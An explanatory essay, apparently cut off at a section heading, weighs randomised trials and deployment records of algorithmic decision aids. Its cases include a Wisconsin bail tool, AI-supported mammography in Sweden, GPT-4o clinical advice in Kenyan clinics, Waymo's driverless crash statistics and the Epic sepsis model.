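The Wisconsin trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool built on 1.5 million cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues report interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. In every case, software used the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation only in cases chosen at random.

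| Judge's decision and recommendation | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released, tool recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge demanded bail, tool recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Both bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5 per cent when the judge had. In most of these disagreements the judge was more lenient than the tool. Seeing the recommendation made the judge demand bail more often where the tool recommended it (52 per cent of cases, up from 43) and less often where the tool recommended release (11 per cent, down from 15). The overall bail rate stayed at about 25 per cent.

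### How the unseen errors cancel

Whether those changes were improvements depends on the number of harmful releases and needless bail orders in each group. The court can count the harmful releases, but selective labels prevent it from counting the needless bail orders. This makes it impossible to calculate the judge's error rate with or without advice, but still possible to calculate the difference between the two rates.

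Let q be the share of defendants who would not offend if released. The judge either releases such a person, which is a correct release, or demands bail, which is needless. So in each group

share with needless bail = q − share with correct release

Chance formed the groups, so q is the same in both, apart from sampling error. When we subtract one group's needless bail from the other's, q cancels. What remains is the difference in correct releases, which the court can count:

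R(with advice) − R(without) = (change in harmful releases) − ℓ × (change in correct releases)

Suppose that in 1,000 cases without advice, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 offend and 600 don't. In 1,000 cases with advice, the judge releases 740, of whom 138 offend and 602 don't. Advice has prevented 12 harmful releases and 2 needless bail orders, since 2 more harmless people went free. Needless bail orders fall by 2 whether q, the share of people who would not offend if released, is 70 per cent (from 100 to 98) or 80 per cent (from 200 to 198).

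The analysis depends on two conditions. First, the recommendation must affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if judges told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous and this changed how they behaved. Second, seeing the recommendation in one case must not influence the judge's decisions in later cases. A judge who sees it in half of all cases might learn what it penalises and use that knowledge in the other half, which would make the recommendation look less influential than it is. The analysis covers only first arrests, partly to make the second condition more plausible.

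Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice had no significant effect on the judge's overall error rate, harmful releases or needless bail, including within groups defined by race or sex. This does not show that the advice is useless, because any effect on accuracy was probably too small for the interim data to detect. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. About a quarter of the defendants committed a new crime, and at that rate a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

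### Bounding the recommendation on its own

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone. But we have the tool's recommendation for every case, so we can use the left-hand column of the table to estimate roughly what would have changed if the court had always followed it.

In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, so we know how those people behaved. If a quarter of them offended, the rate for the whole sample, then following the tool would have prevented 49 harmful releases and added 146 needless bail orders. In 89 cases the judge demanded bail against a recommendation to release, and there the outcome is unknown. Let k be the number of those 89 who would have offended if released. Following the tool would have added k harmful releases and avoided 89 − k needless bail orders. The totals are

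change in harmful releases = k − 49

change in needless bail = 146 − (89 − k) = 57 + k

Needless bail orders rise by between 57 and 146, depending on k, while harmful releases could change by anything from a fall of 49 to a rise of 40. When ℓ is 1, total errors rise by 8 + 2k, or between 8 and 186 in 943 cases. The other half of the trial narrows this range a little, because a judge who had seen the tool's advice to release went against it in only 70 cases.

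The published estimates, which use both groups and allow for chance, show the same pattern. The tool alone would have produced clearly more needless bail, with no clear difference in harmful releases. For values of ℓ between 0.01 and 100, the judge was clearly better if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release, and neither was clearly better below that ratio. The trial therefore doesn't settle the question for someone who accepts the cost estimates that Chouldechova cites, which put ℓ below 0.4. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which would also have demanded needless bail more often than the judge.

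These results are stronger evidence against the tool's recommendations than against the scores behind them. The tool recommended bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25 per cent. A harsher rule will usually produce more needless bail, however well the scores rank people. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm at equal release rates. A higher cut-off in Dane County might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

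The trial also covered only one county and tested a tool that uses few facts. The trial's measure of error leaves out what happens after a bail order, so if a defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge's decision can still count as correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a better rule for when to show the judge the tool's recommendation. The best rule they found showed it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool flagged a risk of violence, and it would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

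### Breast screening in Sweden

A much larger trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), had results more favourable to the machine. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI tested whether software could make the second reader unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

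*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The software therefore determined, without anyone's approval, that roughly nine women in ten would have a single reader. It also marked suspicious spots on images that scored 8 or above. It flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made every recall decision.

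The radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before switching on the marks. That order matters because wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced readers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the most experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

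| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be aggressive.

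Software that cuts radiologists' readings by 44 per cent can be worth having even if it catches no more cancers, as long as it is non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI's margin was 20 per cent, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI to the rate with double reading had to lie below 1.20. In the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

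The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI support passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as fewer missed cancers. The margin is also a value judgement. Twenty per cent of 1.76 is about 0.35, so the designers would accept up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for the saving in work. With a margin of 15 per cent, AI support would have failed on the same data.

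Carelessness in running a non-inferiority trial can help the new method pass. If many women in the AI group had received double reading, the two groups would have had similar results however well or badly the software performed. In MASAI, 342 examinations went to standard reading because the software failed to process them, but these were 0.6 per cent of the AI group, too few to matter.

The evidence on detection is stronger. Radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and the false-positive rate hardly changed. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent, and 262 of the 355 diagnosed in the group without AI, or 73.8 per cent.

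Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 65 between those totals. Many of the extra cancers in the AI group probably had counterparts in the other group that were still undiagnosed when the follow-up ended. Some of these cancers would have become dangerous. Others might never have caused any harm. Diagnosing one of those is called overdiagnosis, and a woman treated for it has had an unnecessary operation. The sensitivity figures count both kinds as successes.

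The details in Hernström and colleagues are fairly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were of the highest grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not rise. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so a direct answer would need longer follow-up.

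MASAI's success also applies to only one way of dividing the work between people and software. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies of several ways and found that when software replaced one of the two readers outright, detection was about the same as with two people. The effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90 per cent rise, and the largest rises came where a positive reading from either the person or the software was enough to recall a woman.

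### Language models with real patients

When image software marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can check it by looking, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference may be why language models have helped doctors less. That is still a hypothesis, and few trials have tested language models on patients whose care depended on the result.

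*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide most of the care at these clinics. As an officer typed up a consultation, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. It randomised 103 officers rather than the patients, because an officer who had seen the advice for one patient might apply it to the next.

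The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. A panel of doctors judged each event without knowing whether the officer had used the model. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

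Adjustments rarely change the direction of a result. The trial randomised 103 officers, which left the groups less balanced than randomising the 9,691 patients individually would have. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. Correcting for that makes sense, but an advantage that appears only after the correction is weak evidence of benefit. Agweyu and colleagues do not claim a benefit. They planned the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2 to 1 per cent, and they conclude that any real benefit is probably modest.

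Reviewers who read 2,000 of the records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the model. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier and larger study at the same clinics, also relied on doctors' ratings of the notes. Agweyu and colleagues report that it found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Better notes may eventually lead to healthier patients, but there was little room for improvement within the trial's two weeks because about 98 per cent of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure.

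Reviewers judged 42 of 1,000 red-alert messages from the model to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They considered the officers' choice to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. The trial's safety reviewers attributed no death or hospital admission to the tool.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined harm more closely, using 1,469 records from mid-2024, when 16 Kenyan clinics were using a tool of this kind. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final record. In 118 consultations, it led the clinician to remove a risk in the original notes. If a risk added and a risk removed are equally serious, the tool did more good than harm overall, though it still added risks for some patients.

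Training may not protect doctors from bad AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All of them could consult a language model while working through six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

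In another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients talked to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. To look for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot, the researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors whose patients had not used it. The classifier did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This suggests that the doctors were still thinking for themselves, but it also means that the chatbot did not detectably improve their decisions.

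### Where trials run out

Trials are poor at finding rare disasters. Google and a Boston hospital let patients talk to the company's medical chatbot, AMIE, before an urgent appointment, while clinicians watched and could step in. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations required a safety stop. If the chance of needing one were p, the probability of seeing none in 98 conversations would be (1 − p)⁹⁸. That equals 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent, so the result is compatible with one conversation in every 33 needing a safety stop.

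Comparing two groups takes far more patients. Six people died during the Kenyan trial. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of so low a death rate, and more after accounting for each officer treating many patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which the required number was above 100,000, and they decided not to extend the trial.

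A trial also leaves most of the surrounding system as it was. In one reported by Sánchez, software that points out suspicious growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A separate study followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. When these doctors worked without it, their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before it arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, however, the software's advantage could appear to grow in a trial that assigns patients one at a time, only because doctors were getting worse at examining the unassisted group.

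Trials of bail tools miss similar effects. If every court in a state followed the same tool, police and prosecutors might change which charges they brought, and a trial in one courtroom would not detect this. Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole counties or hospitals, but a trial with 20 counties has only 20 units to compare, even if those counties hear many thousands of cases.

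Finally, a product may have been replaced by the time its trial results are published. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of its software on women screened from 2021, and the main result came out in 2026, because interval cancers take two years to appear. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and was published in June 2026, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which may well be better but was not tested. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their findings a benchmark for a moment in time.

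A health service could require a trial showing that each new version is non-inferior to the last. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to test a 20 per cent margin, so few versions would be tested. The margins would also compound. If five versions in a row each passed while being 20 per cent worse than the one before, the fifth would miss 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times, as many cancers as the original method. To prevent this, every version has to be compared with the original method, which means that some hospitals must keep paying two radiologists to read each mammogram.

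## The record of deployed systems: driverless cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The journeys were not randomly assigned, so comparisons with human drivers are less balanced than those in a randomised trial like MASAI. But the software does the driving itself, whereas most of the systems in those trials only advised a person, and it has driven far more than would be possible in a trial. Crashes are also easier to score than bail decisions. Driverless cars therefore provide the fullest statistical case so far for a machine doing better than people in public.

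### How many miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The aim is to find the distance that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing without a death:

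(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's total is only about 4 million miles short of this figure. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three of these crashes, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

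In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars, including an empty Waymo, waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, says the crash killed a passenger in another car and a dog. That September an 18-year-old motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, collided with a Waymo that was turning. Seconds later the driver of another car hit him and drove off, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025). The third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, happened after the period that the 271 million miles cover. An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 miles an hour (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). Another crash, in Phoenix on 16 November, involved two Waymos and left one person with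 life-threatening injuries, Wong reported that day in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026).

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers has to include crashes that the Waymo did not cause, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a reckless driver hit a careful one. Nobody has a human death rate sorted by fault, so Waymo's published comparisons include every crash, whoever was to blame.

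The RAND figure also counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts how many of its cars were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two involvements. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a better baseline. It lists 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving in four of Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in 271 million miles, and Waymo had two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the difference falls just short of the usual 95 per cent standard for statistical significance. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result.

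How much farther it needs to drive depends on how much safer the cars are. If H is the human death rate and λ the true rate for the machine, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a difference with 95 per cent confidence is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

If the cars' death rate is 20 per cent below that of human drivers, it would take more than 11 billion miles to show it. Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so that would take about 50 years at the present rate. If the cars' death rate is 80 per cent lower, 580 million miles would probably be enough. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths over that distance, and two or fewer would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. A fleet with an 80 per cent lower rate would cause about 1.3 deaths on average and have an 87 per cent chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo could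 reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

### Waymo's own comparison

There is already plenty of data on less severe crashes. The figures Waymo published in September 2026 compare its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
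| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Waymo's headline figure for the first row is "95% fewer" crashes, or 55 fewer. If 55 is 95 per cent of the expected number, about 58 crashes were expected and about 3 happened. The rates for individual cities imply two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

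Because three serious crashes is a small count, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average is wide. It runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85 to 99 per cent below 58. That range treats the 58 as exact, although it is an estimate. If the right number were 29, the reduction would still be between 70 and 98 per cent. The count may also miss some serious crashes, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report. Five uncounted serious crashes would bring the total to 8, still 86 per cent below 58.

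The deaths in San Francisco and Tempe presumably occurred in two of the three crashes. If so, a 95 per cent cut in serious crashes does not imply a 95 per cent cut in deaths. Two fatal crashes where six were expected is a fall of two-thirds, and even that could be due to chance.

### The insurers' study

Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS study matters more than its smaller mileage suggests. Teoh and colleagues started from the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Data on human drivers' crashes come mostly from police records, which leave out minor bumps. Until June 2025, a company might have had to file a federal report if its driverless car scraped its underside entering a car park, which no human driver would report to the police.

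The researchers therefore read the reports one by one. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They counted "maybe" as yes, which worked against the driverless cars. Of the 159 incidents that met this test, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

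Whether an incident was reportable is a matter of judgement, so the researchers checked their coding against mentions of police involvement in the federal reports. The reports recorded police involvement in 16 per cent of the incidents coded as not reportable, 42 per cent of those coded as maybe reportable and 68 per cent of those coded as definitely reportable.

| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
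|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Over about 50 million driverless miles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction was 60 to 75 per cent. Crashes that injured someone were 81 per cent less frequent. The Austin figure rests on two crashes in little more than half a million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, so the early result was probably due to chance.

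David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also warned that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Coding every report by hand will soon take too long.

### Does the advantage survive a harsher comparison?

For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. One reason for the gap is that Waymo adds an estimate for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, while the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area. Both approaches are defensible, but with a fivefold difference between the baselines, people can reasonably disagree about how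 the cars compare with human drivers.

Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes cuts Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 74 per cent. A much harsher test compares Waymo's own count of injury crashes, which includes very slight injuries, with the lower IIHS baseline. Waymo's rate is then 0.67 per million miles against 1.49 for human drivers, or 55 per cent lower, and in San Francisco it is 47 per cent lower. The reduction is still large, even though this comparison is unfair to Waymo and the years do not match. It is much more certain that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers than how many fewer they have.

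Both studies exclude freeways for Waymo and human drivers alike. That makes the comparison fair but limits what it covers, since 22 per cent of the human crashes in the IIHS areas happened on freeways. Within cities, Waymo and human drivers also use different mixes of roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. None of the cities gets much snow.

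Empty cars may also lower Waymo's injury rate, because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo had passengers. If all 64 cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries at the higher rate, there would have been about 29 such crashes, or 0.58 per million miles, which is still 61 per cent below the human rate. Waymo adds that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by about as much as injury crashes.

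Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars being newer therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

When a Waymo meets something confusing, it can send a question to a remote human agent, who answers while the software keeps control of the driving. The crash figures therefore measure the software and its human helpers together. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a question to an agent in Michigan. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the incident isn't counted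 in any crash rate, although Austin's schools had reported several like it.

Finally, the mileage figures come from Waymo itself. The true distance would have to be about 16 million miles instead of 50 million to erase the 68 per cent reduction in the IIHS study, and an exaggeration that large would be hard to hide. The more serious problem is that no other American company publishes comparable figures. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers considered reportable or possibly so, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from that number. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, and the company most willing to publish its mileage may well be the one with the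 best results.

### Crashes that the cars invite

Counting crashes without regard to fault is fair, but it hides how often the software was to blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the federal reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them, and a vehicle or bicycle hit it from some other direction in another 24. The reporters thought fault was mixed or unclear in only four.

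In crashes to which Waymo may have contributed, the usual mistake was stopping in a bad place. In October 2025, a routing error near the Golden Gate Bridge sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes involving contact with its own car, so it would leave this one out.

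Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, though that difference could be due to chance. A cautious driver can surprise the person behind, so any measure of total harm has to include crashes in which the cautious car is the one hit.

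### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a lower average crash rate is not enough to call driverless cars safe. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he raises two objections that more miles alone would not answer. A fleet could save lives overall while moving risk onto people who never chose to ride in it, such as pedestrians. It could also have a low average crash rate and still do things that would count as negligent in a human driver. Koopman has also stressed how many miles it takes to learn anything about deaths, and Waymo's own policy on reporting deaths supports this point.

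Waymo has a good reply to the first objection, since its data show a larger fall in crashes that injure pedestrians than in injury crashes generally. Independent support is limited, because the IIHS study has only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. Waymo's estimated crash rate for cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 62 per cent lower to almost four times as high.

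The second objection is harder to answer with statistics. A driver who passes a stopped school bus has done something wrong even if no child was crossing, and a good record elsewhere doesn't excuse it. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a person could have. The NTSB reports minor injuries. A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, and comparing crash rates can't settle whether the car should have been going more slowly too.

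A related complaint is that the human average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that its comparison measures the effect on today's roads. That is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it is too low a standard for a sober, attentive person deciding whether to ride in one. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's.

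### What a good average cannot rule out

Software engineers faced the problem of measuring very rare failures long before driverless cars. A common target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the same reasoning as the RAND calculation, 95 per cent confidence in that rate requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one test system about 340,000 years, or a thousand running at once about 340 years. In their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not feasibly establish such low failure rates.

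Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and we knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, so that every rate seemed equally likely. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of a thousand more, but they are very little evidence about a billion. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof about part of the design.

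Miles driven are a reasonable unit of evidence about ordinary crashes, because one car's bad turn in Phoenix has little to do with another's in Atlanta. But unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so a single fault can affect every car at once, and miles are the wrong unit for that risk. In April 2026, taxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Driving more miles per year adds no evidence about such an event, because the whole fleet counts as only one case.

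A rare failure that affects many cars at once could cause more serious crashes than the cars prevent. Waymo estimates that it now prevents one serious crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad update or a cyberattack would cause 600 serious crashes in a day once every ten years on average. That would add 60 a year, but there would still be about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no such event in the six years since Waymo opened its service to the public. Nobody has shown that the risk is anywhere near this large. But the crash record can't rule it out, so a regulator has to look at how the company tests updates, releases them in stages and protects its network.

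### New software, new roads

The 271 million miles also combine different versions of Waymo's software and vehicles. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each, and it points out that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure what the service has done so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the next version.

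How long a new version takes to build its own safety record depends on the kind of crash. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks, RAND's death rate and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. It assumes that the new version has no crashes of that kind, so these are the shortest possible times.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1–2 days |
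| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3–4 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

A version that injures people more often than human drivers do would therefore show up quickly in the crash data, though only after the injuries had happened. The company is likely to replace a version before there is enough evidence to judge its death rate. If an update is small, miles driven by the earlier version still provide some evidence about the new one, but how much weight to give them is an engineering judgement that can't be made from the crash data. The human death rate used for comparison also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars improved.

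The same question applies to new cities. Waymo has some evidence here, since injury crashes fell by at least 65 per cent in all five areas despite large differences in traffic. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in an update from Waymo (2026) that this consistency supports the conclusions. It also makes success in a sixth similar city more likely. But the evidence on serious crashes in Atlanta is weaker. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 of them over the 8.6 million miles to June. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about 15 per cent of the time. Confidence that Waymo reduces serious crashes in Atlanta therefore still depends mostly on its results in Phoenix and San Francisco.

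Driving on freeways was a bigger change for Waymo, and it went badly. In November 2026, California banned the company's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. The freeway incidents do not contradict the record on city streets, which never covered freeways.

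### A system that did worse away from home

The Epic sepsis model shows what can happen when nobody keeps such a record. It did much worse in an independent test than its developer had advertised. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in which 2,552 patients developed sepsis. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for someone who had sepsis.

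One hospital system may be unusual, as Austin was in the IIHS study. But doctors in Michigan had no warning from the developer's figures, and they could learn how the model performed on their own patients only by going back through the records. Companies must report driverless car crashes to the federal government. A missed sepsis case is harder to notice, because staff on the ward see no alert, just as they would for a patient who is not at risk.

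## Government decisions that cannot be repeated or scored

The hospital in Michigan could use its records to count the sepsis cases its software had missed. A government that has gone to war, passed a law or changed interest rates usually has nothing comparable to count. It made one decision in circumstances that will not recur, and it saw only what followed the option it chose.

### One vote on interest rates

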